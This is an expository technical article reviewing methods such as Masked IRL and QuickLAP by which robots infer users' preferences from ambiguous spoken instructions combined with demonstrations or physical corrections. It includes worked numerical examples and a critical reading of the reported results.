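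The sum runs over every state s on the demonstrated path and every one of the 19 numbers, indexed by j. The altered state s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same as s except that number j has a random amount between 0 and 1 added to it. The mask entry mⱼ is 1 for relevant numbers, so the factor 1 − mⱼ removes them from the sum and the reward remains free to depend on them. The model then minimizes

total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

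where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, which is low when the demonstrations are probable under the learned reward. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

In the two-path example, suppose for simplicity that the state consists of only three distances: to the laptop, to the person, and from the straight line. Without a mask, the wrong weights of (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) fit the demonstration better than the true weights of (1, 0, 0), giving it a probability of 85% instead of 73%. The IRL loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.16 for the wrong weights and 0.31 for the true ones.

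Now we add the mask for "Stay away from the laptop", which is (1, 0, 0). The random amount averages 0.5, so under the wrong weights, changing the distance to the person changes the score by an average of 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29. Changing the distance from the straight line has the same effect. The two changes add up to 0.58 for each state and 2.89 for the five states on the path.

| Weights | IRL loss | Masking loss | Total with λ = 1 |
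|---|---|---|---|
| (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) | 0.16 | 2.89 | 3.05 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The true weights now have the lower loss by a wide margin, and no other weights of length at most 1 do better. One demonstration was enough because the mask ruled out the two competing explanations.

### Why not delete the irrelevant numbers?

Hwang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, explicit masking, which sets every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the reward model. This works well with perfect masks, but language models make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the two approaches differently.

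Suppose the user demonstrates the curved path ten times. Nine masks are correct, but one wrongly marks the distance to the person as relevant and the distance to the laptop as irrelevant. Explicit masking then removes the distance to the laptop from that demonstration, and the only remaining explanation for the detour is that the user wants the mug near the person. The other nine demonstrations provide no evidence against this, because their masks set the distance to the person to zero. The best-fitting weights are about (0.98, −0.18, 0), so the robot learns mostly the right preference, but also a slight preference for carrying coffee close to people.

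With the masking loss, the model receives every number in all ten demonstrations. The nine correct masks penalize any weight on the person, and the one wrong mask penalizes the weight on the laptop. With λ = 1, the nine correct masks easily outweigh the wrong one in setting the person's weight, and the demonstrations provide just enough evidence to keep the laptop's weight at 1, so the robot learns exactly (1, 0, 0).

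This tolerance depends on λ. In the same example with λ = 2, the penalty from the single wrong mask outweighs all the evidence from the demonstrations. The laptop's weight falls to zero along with the others, and the robot learns nothing. The best λ depends on the scale of the reward and the number of mask errors, so someone has to tune it for each application.

### Does masking help when instructions are clear?

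Hwang and colleagues first tested the masking loss with complete instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The simulated users' preferences depended on up to five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. The researchers drew 40 of the 242 possible preferences for training and 30 for testing, with up to ten demonstrations for each. The test trajectories were new, with the objects in new places.

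The measure of success was win rate, the share of sampled pairs of test-set trajectories that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the user's true reward. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%. Every pair counts equally, so misranking two nearly equal trajectories lowers the win rate as much as ranking a terrible one above an excellent one.

Masked IRL matched or outperformed a language-conditioned reward model trained without the masking loss, for both simple and complicated preferences. The model without the masking loss needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable win rate. Explicit masking also beat this baseline when the masks were perfect. With masks from the language model, explicit masking did poorly and its disadvantage grew with the number of demonstrations, while Masked IRL still performed well.

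The researchers trained the models further on demonstrations of the 30 test preferences before measuring the win rate on them. The simulated results therefore measure how quickly a model adapts to new preferences when given demonstrations. They don't show that it would understand a new user's instruction without any.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu examined where the benefit comes from by training a separate reward model for each preference, with and without a masking loss. The loss helped most when the user cared about only one feature, and its advantage shrank as the number of relevant features rose to five. This would be expected if the loss works by removing distractions, since there is almost nothing to mask when a user cares about every feature. The result also suggests that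 the method suits short instructions about a single object, which are the most likely to have gaps.

### How well does it complete ambiguous instructions?

For the ambiguity test, Hwang and colleagues used only six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. For each one, software generated a referent-omitted instruction ("Stay away") and an expression-omitted one ("Table"), and paired them with ten demonstrations. The researchers left out preferences about several features because commands like "Stay away from this and close to that" would have sounded unnatural. The test therefore did not cover users who care about two things but don't mention either in their instruction.

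The demonstrations clearly helped the language model, which recovered the right command in 76.4% of cases, averaged over five rounds of queries. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have to guess among three objects for "Stay away" and between two relations for "Table". It would be right about 42% of the time if both kinds of instruction were equally common.

The scoring was also slightly generous, because the language model could return two commands and the researchers counted the answer as correct if either matched. It returned 1.12 commands on average, so about 12% of its answers contained two. Even if all of those paired a right command with a wrong one, the model gave the right command alone at least 64% of the time.

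Hwang and colleagues then compared the masks that the language model produced from ambiguous, completed and clear instructions. They scored them in three ways:

- Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that really are relevant.
- Recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask marks.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

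For example, suppose the user wants the mug kept away from the laptop, and the four relevant numbers are the horizontal positions of the hand and the laptop. Given only "Stay away", a cautious language model might mark these four and four others that describe the person, the table and the hand's height. It marked all the relevant numbers, so recall is 1, but half of the numbers it marked are irrelevant, so precision is 0.5. The F1 score is 0.67.

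| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Completed from the demonstration | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

The scores show that when an instruction leaves out the object, the language model marks too many numbers as relevant, like the cautious answer in the example. Completing the instruction closes about half the gap in F1 between ambiguous and clear instructions, entirely by raising precision. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the model marks are irrelevant.

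According to the paper's caption for these results, all metrics improved, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. The drop is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty, so it may be chance. Wrong guesses by the language model are also a plausible cause. If the model wrongly completes "Stay away" as "Stay away from the person", the mask omits the laptop. In the example, the mask would contain two of the four relevant numbers and two irrelevant ones, so precision and recall would both be 0.5. A wrong guess is worse than a cautious mask here because the masking loss then trains the robot to ignore the object the user cares about.

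### What the 21.4% improvement measures

On preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the language-conditioned baseline trained on ambiguous instructions. This is probably a relative increase, because Hwang and colleagues also use a relative figure for F1, describing its rise from 0.670 to 0.783 as 16.9%. If so, a baseline win rate of 55% would mean a win rate of about 67% for Masked IRL.

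At test time, the researchers gave ambiguous instructions to the models that had trained on them and completed instructions to the others. Even a well-trained model can't identify which object the user meant from "Stay away" alone. The improvement therefore combines the effects of masking, cleaner training data and a more informative test instruction. The completed instructions also helped the baseline, which suggests that a good part of the gain does not depend on masking.

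Completing an instruction also requires a demonstration, both during training and in use. Training already includes demonstrations, so this step can help separate those of users like Ana and Ben, who said the same words but meant different things. If the language model completes their instructions correctly, the reward model receives two labels instead of one. But the step doesn't help a new user who says "Stay away" without giving a demonstration. The workshop version tested the case where a new user gives one demonstration along with the instruction, and reported a win rate of 63.1%, lower than with clear instructions. Hwang and colleagues suggested that errors in completing the instructions might explain the difference.

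The training data were also better than a robot could count on. The researchers trained the reward models on the most accurate of the five rounds of completed instructions, which only someone who knows the true preferences can pick out. The choice probably made little difference, because mask quality hardly varied between rounds, but using the average round would have been fairer.

Anyone repeating the experiment should also check which language model they are using. According to the paper, GPT-5 completes the instructions, but the notebook for this step in Hwang and colleagues' released code calls GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model. The code also includes a version that gives the language model pictures of the trajectory instead of a table of numbers. This might suit the model better, but the paper reports no results for it.

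### On a real robot

For the test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. They demonstrated each of 50 preferences twice in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. This time the researchers tested the models on new preferences without further training.

Besides win rate, Hwang and colleagues measured regret, the true reward of the best available path minus that of the path the robot chose. In the two-path example, the user who cares about the laptop gives the curved path 3 points and the straight path 2, so a robot that goes straight has a regret of 1. Regret is closer than win rate to what a user would notice, because a robot could rank many mediocre paths correctly and still choose a bad one, or make mistakes low in the ranking that never affect what it does.

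Masked IRL's regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks from the language model. Masked IRL also had a higher win rate. It did better on a third measure, how much the reward changes when irrelevant numbers change, but the masking loss trains the model to minimize almost exactly that. The regret result is better evidence because the training does not use regret.

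The paper describes no test of ambiguous instructions on the real arm, and the example on Hwang and colleagues' project page is the full sentence "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face." In the released code, the real-robot mode turns off the step that completes instructions, with the note "not supported for real robot". The abstract mentions the real robot and robustness to ambiguous language in the same sentence, but the evidence for that robustness comes only from simulation.

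Real demonstrations could be harder to interpret, because people who guide a jointed arm by hand don't follow the shortest path exactly, even when they have no preference about the route. If a user swings the mug towards the table's edge because her elbow is in the way, the language model may mistake the detour for a preference. In simulation, GPT-5 explained paths that software had generated, and nobody has reported how often it mistakes people's accidental movements for preferences.

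### When the demonstration is ambiguous too

Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path can identify the intended object only if the distance to that object changes differently from the distances to the others. This depends on where the objects are. The table below shows three scenes in which the user wants the mug kept away from the laptop and demonstrates a path that does this. Each change is the difference in summed distance, in metres, between her path and the shortest path.

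| Scene | Change in distance to laptop | Change in distance to person | "Stay away" could mean | "Laptop" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and person on opposite sides | +1 | −1 | Laptop | Stay away |
| Laptop and person side by side | +1 | +1 | Laptop, person or both | Stay away |
| Both far from the shortest path | 0 | 0 | Laptop, person or both | Stay away or don't care |

A missing relation is easier to recover from a demonstration than a missing object. For "Laptop", the robot only needs to check whether the demonstrated path is closer to the laptop or farther from it than the shortest path. For "Stay away", it has to make that comparison for every object, and one demonstration may not show which object the user meant. In the second scene, the demonstration differs from the shortest path, but the difference has two explanations, and even a better language model could not choose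 between them on this evidence. In the third scene, the shortest path already suits the user, so there is no difference to explain.

In the second scene, the prompt directs the language model to return both "Stay away from the laptop" and "Stay away from the person". The demonstration then enters the training data twice, once under each command. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a way to get more training examples, and it probably does little harm to what the reward model learns about the two commands, because the path keeps clear of both the laptop and the person. But it leaves open what this user wants. Suppose the robot gives both commands equal weight and later finds the laptop and the person on opposite sides. In the two-path example, the straight path has distances of 2 and 4 and the curved path has 3 and 3. Both add up to 6, so the paths score equally and the robot may carry the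 mug straight past the laptop.

As in the two-path example, another demonstration with the objects moved can help show what the instruction meant. Masked IRL doesn't use this, because the language model completes each pair of demonstration and instruction separately, even when ten pairs come from the same user. Combining the answers might improve accuracy. If each answer is right 76.4% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over three demonstrations would be right about 86% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, since a language model that is wrong about one path over the laptop will probably be wrong about similar ones.

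The method also can't detect when its interpretation is uncertain, because it outputs a list of commands with no probabilities. Hwang and colleagues leave explicit estimates of uncertainty in the masks to future work. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) had already included uncertainty estimates in an earlier approach. Its method looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. A language model then lists hidden preferences that could explain the difference and gives each a probability. The robot adopts a preference if it is much more probable than the others, and asks the user if the probabilities are spread out. This method learns actions directly rather than a reward, but a robot could use the same check to detect that "Stay away" still has two readings. The check depends on the language model giving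 low probabilities when it is unsure.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a newer paper from the same MIT laboratory as Masked IRL, acknowledges that one demonstration may fit many sets of features. Unlike Masked IRL, its method, FLEX, therefore uses only language to decide which features matter and uses demonstrations to set their weights. When a user corrects the robot, a language model may add a feature, broaden an existing one from "laptop" to "electronics", or remove one that no longer matters. Removing features serves the same purpose as the relevance mask, but the language model judges whole features such as "distance to laptop" rather than raw coordinates. The language model made the wrong decision in 4 of 105 trials, but the trials used corrections such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", so the low error rate doesn't carry over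 to vaguer ones such as "Stay away".

FLEX has less information than Masked IRL when an instruction doesn't name the object. Its prompt for adding a feature includes the scene and the user's earlier corrections, but no demonstration. If several objects could explain the user's words, the prompt instructs the language model to choose the most likely one. The robot would thus rely on common sense to interpret "Stay away", and the paper acknowledges that common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences.

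FLEX adds the chance to correct a wrong guess. In a study with 12 participants, each person watched the simulated robot, typed a correction, and saw the robot's new behaviour, five times in a row. A user whose "Stay away" sent the mug around the wrong object could reply "I meant the laptop". But she has to notice the mistake first, and if the laptop and the person are side by side, the robot's path may look right to her. Mistakes were easier to spot in the study than they would be at home, because participants saw the robot's path next to the ideal one.

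## How should a robot combine an unclear remark with a physical correction?

A user who sees a robot making a mistake may push it and say something at the same time. Masked IRL uses a complete demonstration to interpret an unclear remark, but a push lasts only a second or two, and the user wants the robot to learn from it before the task is over. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two signals with a short formula. A language model interprets the remark and estimates its confidence in that interpretation, and the formula gives the push more weight when confidence is low.

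Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on a simulated car that drives itself but lets the person at the wheel intervene. Their revised version, published at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, adds tests on a simulated robot arm.

### One push, several features

Suppose the car is about to pass close to a traffic cone and the driver steers away from it. This moves the car farther from the cone but also out of the centre of its lane. Distance to the cone and lane alignment are both features with values between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. ΔΦ is the change that the correction makes to a feature's total, compared with the path the robot had planned. Here, ΔΦ is +0.5 for distance to the cone and −0.4 for lane alignment.

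The standard way to learn from a push is to add a multiple of ΔΦ to each weight. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) describes the same behaviour for an arm carrying a coffee cup. If the multiple is 1, the car's weight on cone distance rises by 0.5, as it should, but its weight on lane alignment falls by 0.4. The driver left the lane only because of the cone, yet the car will give less priority to staying in its lane, even on an empty road.

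This is a credit assignment problem, because the robot must decide which of the changes the person wanted. Losey and colleagues earlier proposed assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot infers which feature the push most likely concerned and updates only that weight. The user can still correct a different feature a moment later. But the robot has to identify the feature from the push alone, which is difficult when leaving the lane and avoiding the cone are almost the same movement. A remark such as "Stay away from the cones" would make clear which feature the person meant.

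### What the language model extracts

QuickLAP asks a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, for three values per feature:

- The relevance mask r is 1 if the remark concerns the feature and 0 if it does not.
- The suggested change μ says how much the feature's weight should rise or fall.
- The confidence m, between 0 and 1, says how sure the language model is about μ.

The first request produces the mask. Its prompt contains the driver's remark, the change in each feature, and a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. The second request produces μ and m. Its prompt adds the current weights and advice to be conservative about confidence. Neither request needs training on driving or on this user.

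QuickLAP's mask has the same purpose as Masked IRL's, but it marks whole features instead of coordinates. Masked IRL has no counterpart to the other two values, confidence and μ. In an example from Abi Nader and colleagues, a driver says "Stay away!" while making a correction that involves both a cone and a puddle. The mask should then include both features, with moderate confidence and a small μ. If she mentions the cones, the mask should include only cone distance, with high confidence and a large μ.

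The software also limits μ to five times the size of ΔΦ for the same feature. This keeps a language model from making extreme changes, but it also prevents a remark from affecting a feature that the push didn't change. If a driver steers around a cone and says "slow down a bit", but the car's speed hasn't changed, the robot learns nothing about speed.

### Deriving the update

QuickLAP applies Bayes' rule to the push and the remark together. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so their logarithms add up. For one feature, let x be the change in its weight. The log-posterior, which measures how plausible each value of x is after the push and the remark, is

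log P(x) = ΔΦ · x − (Λ/2) · x² − (μ − x)² ÷ (2σ²) + constant

The first term comes from the push and uses the noisily rational model, simplified so that the person compares her corrected path only with the robot's planned path. If the push increased a feature, this term favours raising that feature's weight, and larger increases have a stronger effect.

The second term keeps each feature's weight near its current value. Its strength is Λ = 1 ÷ (α · (r + ε)), where r is the feature's mask value, α is a base step size and ε is a small constant. Λ is small for features that the remark concerns, so their weights can change freely, and very large for all other features, so their weights barely move.

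The third term pulls x towards the language model's suggestion μ. The variance σ² measures how far off the suggestion might be, so the pull is stronger when σ² is smaller. QuickLAP computes σ² from the confidence m.

The most plausible x is at the peak of this function, where its slope is zero:

ΔΦ − Λx + (μ − x) ÷ σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and solving for x gives the update:

x = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) ÷ (Λσ² + 1)

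This is a weighted average of the change the push would make to the weight on its own, ΔΦ ÷ Λ, and the change the language model would make, μ. The push's share of the average is Λσ² ÷ (Λσ² + 1), which grows as the language model becomes less certain.

As an example, suppose σ² = (1 − m) ÷ (0.01 + m), Λ = 0.99, and the driver's push raises cone distance by 0.5. The values of m and μ below are illustrative and do not come from a language model.

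| Remark | m | μ | σ² | Part due to push | Part due to remark | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay away from the cones" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "Stay away" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.26 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The clear remark determines nearly the whole update, but the push determines most of it when the remark is vague. The push alone would have raised the weight by 0.51, slightly more than the push and "Stay away" did together. The formula treats the language model's conservative estimate of 0.4 as evidence that the right change is about 0.4, so a vague remark can slow learning a little.

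The mask largely prevents the push from lowering the weight on lane alignment. With the same constants, a feature outside the mask has Λ = 100, so if the language model suggests no change, the push lowers the feature's weight by at most 0.004, compared with 0.40 when the robot learns from the push alone.

The mask may be too broad. Suppose the language model gave a puddle the same values as the cone because "Stay away" could mean either, and the driver's push also took the car towards the puddle, with a ΔΦ of −0.3. The weight on the cone still rises by 0.47, but the weight on the puddle falls by 0.09. The push has shown that "Stay away" referred to the cone, although it has also made the car slightly less careful about puddles. As with a demonstration, a push can single out the cone only if the puddle is on the other side.

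Abi Nader and colleagues give inconsistent formulas for σ². Their appendix squares the expression used here, which makes the switch between relying on the push and relying on the remark sharper. With the squared expression, the clear remark in the example would give 0.99 and the vague one 0.49.

### Results with simulated users

The main measure in the experiments is normalised mean squared error (NMSE), the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Software first scales both lists of weights to length 1, so that only their relative sizes and signs matter, and then computes

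NMSE = (sum of squared differences between the two lists) ÷ d

where d is the number of features. An error of 0 means that the robot has learned exactly how the features trade off against each other. The two-path example of the coffee mug had three features, true weights of (1, 0, 0) and learned weights of (0.58, −0.58, 0.58), which gives an NMSE of 0.28. The measure covers weights only, so a robot with a sizeable error could still behave well if the wrong weights don't affect its path.

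The arm had to carry a block to a goal, with an obstacle on the shortest route. Moving away from the obstacle usually meant moving away from the goal too, so a push could be mistaken for a dislike of the goal. The simulated user's corrections came with one of six remarks, including "Avoid the obstacle", "Go left" and "AHH!". Abi Nader and colleagues compared QuickLAP with three other methods. One learned from corrections alone, and another used the remark only to produce the mask. The third, language-only, left the push out of the formula and relied on the language model's suggestions.

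| Method | NMSE, robot arm |
|---|---|
| Corrections alone | 0.102 |
| Corrections with mask | 0.100 |
| Language-only | 0.043 |
| QuickLAP | 0.044 |

Language more than halved the error through the suggested changes and the confidence attached to them. The mask contributed almost nothing. Adding the push to the formula made no difference, since the language-only method did just as well.

The driving tests used four scenes and six remarks, from "Be careful" through "Watch out for that thing" to "Steer clear of the cone". The simulated driver always meant the cone. Planning software that knew the true weights produced the corrections, so they had none of the clumsy movements a person might make. The table shows the errors after four corrections.

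| Driving scene | Corrections alone | Corrections with mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three methods in every scene, and its error after one correction was lower than the other two methods' error after four. In the four-lane scene, the language-only method again matched it, at 0.20. The gains were smaller in the scenes with other cars, perhaps because the simulated driver never mentioned cars, though it cared even more about them than about cones.

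According to its abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by over 70% compared with both corrections alone and simpler ways of using language. This is true only in the scene with a cone and a puddle. Compared with corrections alone, the reduction is also 70% in the scene with just a cone, but it is 23% and 35% in the other two scenes and 56% for the arm.

In the driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the paper reports a mean of 0.076 for QuickLAP across the six remarks, with a standard error of 0.109. The standard error of six values that can't be negative is never larger than their mean, so the 0.109 must be a mistake or a different statistic. The mean agrees with the paper's separate results for each remark.

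The driving errors may also be on a different scale from the arm's. If the paper's statement that the weights were "initialized equally" means that every feature started with the same weight, the definition gives an error of only 0.13 in the cone scene before any learning, which is lower than QuickLAP's 0.21 after four corrections. More likely, the driving figures leave out the division by d. The starting error would then be 0.50, so QuickLAP would have improved the weights and corrections alone would have made them worse. The ranking of methods within a scene is the same either way.

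### Did vague remarks work as well as clear ones?

QuickLAP's average error over the four driving scenes ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across the six remarks, compared with 0.51 for corrections alone. Even the least helpful remark therefore reduced the error by about 45%.

But these remarks were less ambiguous than they sound. In the simplest scene, "that thing" can only mean the cone. In the other scenes, avoiding the cone typically took the car closer to a puddle or another car, so the cone was the only object that the correction moved away from. The list of feature changes given to the language model showed this. A harder test would put the cone and another car on the same side, but the scene descriptions don't include such a case.

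The language model needs information about the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues also tried giving it the remark without any physical information and report that performance dropped, especially in complex scenes. This explains why the language-only method did so well in the other tests. Its formula left out the push, but its prompt included the change in every feature, so the language model could use the push to interpret the remark.

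### Results with people

Twelve expert users then corrected the simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, while explaining their corrections aloud. Each used corrections alone, the language-only method and QuickLAP in random order. As in the simulation, both methods that used language had lower errors than corrections alone, and their errors differed little.

The larger study involved 15 non-expert users aged 22 to 35 from the local campus community, many with a technical background. They corrected the simulated car with a steering wheel. Each participant first saw the driving style to teach, then gave corrections, then watched the car drive with the weights it had learned. Everyone did this three times, each time with a different method and scene.

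| Measure | Corrections alone | Language-only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMSE | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandable (seven-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaborative (seven-point scale) | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Predictable (seven-point scale) | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Easy to use (seven-point scale) | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than corrections alone (p = .040) and the language-only method (p = .015), and participants ranked it above both. They also rated it significantly more understandable than corrections alone. The differences in ease of use and predictability could be due to chance.

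The evidence that people found QuickLAP more collaborative is weaker than it appears. The first version of the paper reports p = .048 for the overall difference between the three methods, but the test statistic reported with it, F(2, 28) = 2.714, corresponds to p = .084. The published version reports only the comparison between QuickLAP and corrections alone (p = .029).

QuickLAP also reduced error much less for the non-experts than in simulation. In the same three scenes, average error fell by 54% for the simulated users, from 0.45 to 0.21, but by only 21% for the non-experts. With the non-experts, QuickLAP ended up about as far from the true weights as corrections alone had in simulation, though they may not have given the same number of corrections as the simulated users.

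### Why language-only learning got worse

The language-only method matched QuickLAP in simulation but did no better than corrections alone with non-expert users. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this mainly to how people talk. The simulated remarks corresponded closely to features, so the language model could easily turn "Avoid the obstacle" into a higher weight on cone distance. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which would be clear to another driver, but no feature represents which lane the car is in. Lane alignment measures only how well the car is centred in its lane. The language model therefore has to infer the reason for the manoeuvre, and if it infers the wrong one, the language-only method has no other information to correct the error.

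People also made mistakes. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone". The language model could recover from the second mistake because the list of features included cones but no coins.

The study doesn't compare speech alone with speech plus a physical correction, because the language-only method also had the correction in its prompt. It suggests that when people speak indirectly, giving the correction to a language model is not enough, and that the correction should also enter the formula directly. A robot that heard only the remarks would probably have done even worse than the language-only method.

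Part of the gap may come from the procedure. According to the first version of the paper, participants in the language-only condition gave their feedback in language and moved the steering wheel to start the five-second recording. If some moved it only for that purpose, the language model received a less informative correction than in the QuickLAP condition. It is also hard to tell whether expertise explains why the experts' results resembled the simulation results, because the experts used a different robot and task.

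### When the words and the push disagree

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP's formula prevented an incorrect update for the one participant who steered the wrong way, but they acknowledge that they did not formally test contradictory input. The formula does not guarantee a good result. The table uses the earlier example's illustrative values, except that the driver steers towards the cone by mistake, so ΔΦ is −0.5.

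| Remark | Change in the weight on cone distance |
|---|---|
| None | −0.51 |
| "Stay away" (m = 0.3, μ = 0.4) | −0.23 |
| "Stay away from the cones" (m = 0.9, μ = 1) | +0.85 |

With the clear remark, the car learns to give the cone more weight despite the steering. With the vague remark, it still learns to give the cone less weight, but the drop is smaller than with no remark. For the same suggested change of 0.4, the confidence would have to exceed about 0.55 for the weight to rise.

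The formula includes a confidence value for the remark but not for the physical correction. A sudden jerk of the wheel and a careful correction count equally if they change the features by the same amount. When the remark and the correction conflict, the robot can therefore take into account only how clear the words were, even if the steering was obviously a slip. If the conflict is strong, a robot could instead wait to learn anything until the user has explained what she meant.

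### Can the robot trust the confidence?

The weighting works only if the language model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. QuickLAP assumes that it is, and that the suggested changes are correct on average. Abi Nader and colleagues call calibration an open challenge and did not test how wrong confidence values would affect the results. They suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating uncertainty, as one possible remedy.

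Overconfidence would do the most damage when the push is most useful, which is when the language model has misinterpreted the remark. Suppose the driver says "Stay away" and means the cone, but the language model interprets this as the puddle, with a confidence of m = 0.9 and μ = 1. Her push moved the car towards the puddle (ΔΦ = −0.3), which is evidence against this interpretation, but the weight on the puddle still rises by 0.87. With a confidence of 0.3, it would have risen by only 0.10. At a confidence of exactly 1, the variance is zero and the robot adopts the suggestion regardless of the push.

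The formula may also make the robot overconfident because it counts the push twice. The derivation treats μ as separate evidence about what the user wants, but the language model generates μ from input that includes the feature changes caused by the push and the weights "after a Physical Intervention Update". If an accidental movement distorts μ, the same error affects the weights both directly through the push and again through μ.

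Speed is a smaller concern. In the study with the arm, recording the remark took about one second, transcription one to two seconds, and each of the two requests to the language model 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, for a total of roughly three to six seconds. The push changes the path at once, so the delay matters only if the robot needs the new weights immediately. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 40 to 80 metres in that time and might already have reached the next cone. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and faster transcription could reduce the delay to less than a second.

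### Preferences outside the feature list

QuickLAP can change only the weights of features that a programmer has chosen in advance. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured the effect of missing features on learning from corrections without language. A simulated human taught a real robot with one demonstration and 19 corrections. When one or more features were missing, their method outperformed both a method that relied on pre-programmed features and one that first learned the missing features from ten extra demonstrations per feature.

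Language creates a further difficulty for QuickLAP when the list of features is incomplete. Abi Nader and colleagues say that the robot relies more on the push when a remark doesn't correspond to any feature. The formula does this only if the mask still includes the features that the push changed. For example, if the language model marks cone distance as relevant to "move to the right lane" but with low confidence, the push raises the weight on cone distance, as intended. If the model marks no feature as relevant, which would be a reasonable answer to the question in its prompt, every Λ becomes very large. With the constants from the worked example, the push would then raise the weight on cone distance by at most 0.005, compared with 0.51 if the person had said nothing. A simple safeguard would be to ignore an empty mask and learn from the correction alone.

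## What can a robot infer from context and past behaviour without asking?

A user with both hands full can say "Stay away" but can't demonstrate a path or push the arm. The robot has to interpret her words using other evidence, such as the objects in view, what she was doing before she spoke, what people usually want in such a scene, and what it remembers about her.

### Why did she say it that way?

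People routinely understand more than a sentence states, and linguists call the study of how they do it pragmatics. A pragmatic listener asks which preference would have led this speaker, in this scene, to choose these words. Bayes' rule turns the question into a formula:

P(preference | words, scene) ∝ P(words | preference, scene) × P(preference | scene)

The first factor on the right is a model of the speaker, which gives the probability that someone with a given preference would use these words in this situation. The second factor is the prior, the probability of the preference before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one.

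The speaker model lets a robot learn from what the user could have said but didn't. Suppose the user is standing on one side of the arm, the laptop is on the other, and she is equally likely to want the mug kept away from herself or from the laptop. "Stay away" fits both preferences. She could also have said "Stay away from me", which is just as easy, or "Stay away from the laptop", which takes more effort. In this example, the easy phrases have an ease factor of 1 and the laptop phrase has a factor of 0.5.

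We assume the speaker chooses each phrase with probability proportional to its informativeness times its ease. Informativeness is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally would assign to her intended meaning. It is 0.5 for "Stay away" and 1 for a phrase that names the right object.

| What she means | Score of "Stay away" | Score of the full phrase | How often she stays vague |
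|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Herself | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/3 |

She is vague more often when she means the laptop, so hearing "Stay away" raises the probability of the laptop from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6. If both full phrases were equally easy to say, she would be vague a third of the time in either case and the probability would stay at 0.5. The inference therefore depends on how well the robot can estimate the effort each phrase takes.

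This inference is also weak. Even if naming the laptop were so hard that she never did it, the probability of the laptop reading would rise only to 0.75. A strong prior easily outweighs the inference. If 80% of people in this position worry about being scalded, the laptop reading has a probability of 0.27.

The robot can also learn from earlier behaviour. Suppose it saw her move the laptop away from some wet cups a minute ago. Someone who wants to protect the laptop might do that 60% of the time, and someone worried only about herself 10% of the time. Multiplying the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by these rates gives 0.36 and 0.04, so the probability that she wants to protect the laptop rises to 0.9. A demonstration provides context in the same way, except that the user gives it on purpose.

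### Learning how one speaker talks

A speaker model that suits most people may be wrong about an individual, since one person identifies objects by colour and another by pattern. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested whether a learner can learn such habits. Their teacher and learner were both artificial, and the learner used a simulated robot arm to move three blocks, one plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue. Each goal was to put two of the blocks together, and an instruction could mention only one attribute of each block.

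The instruction "Put the red block next to the blue one" fits two of the three goals. If the teacher picks at random among all valid phrasings, the learner can assign those two goals probabilities of only 53% and 47%. After each instruction from the teacher, the learner therefore sent back its own instruction for its inferred goal, and the teacher reported whether this matched. After a mismatch, a pragmatic learner lowered the probability of using that wording for that goal by 0.1, while a literal learner made no change.

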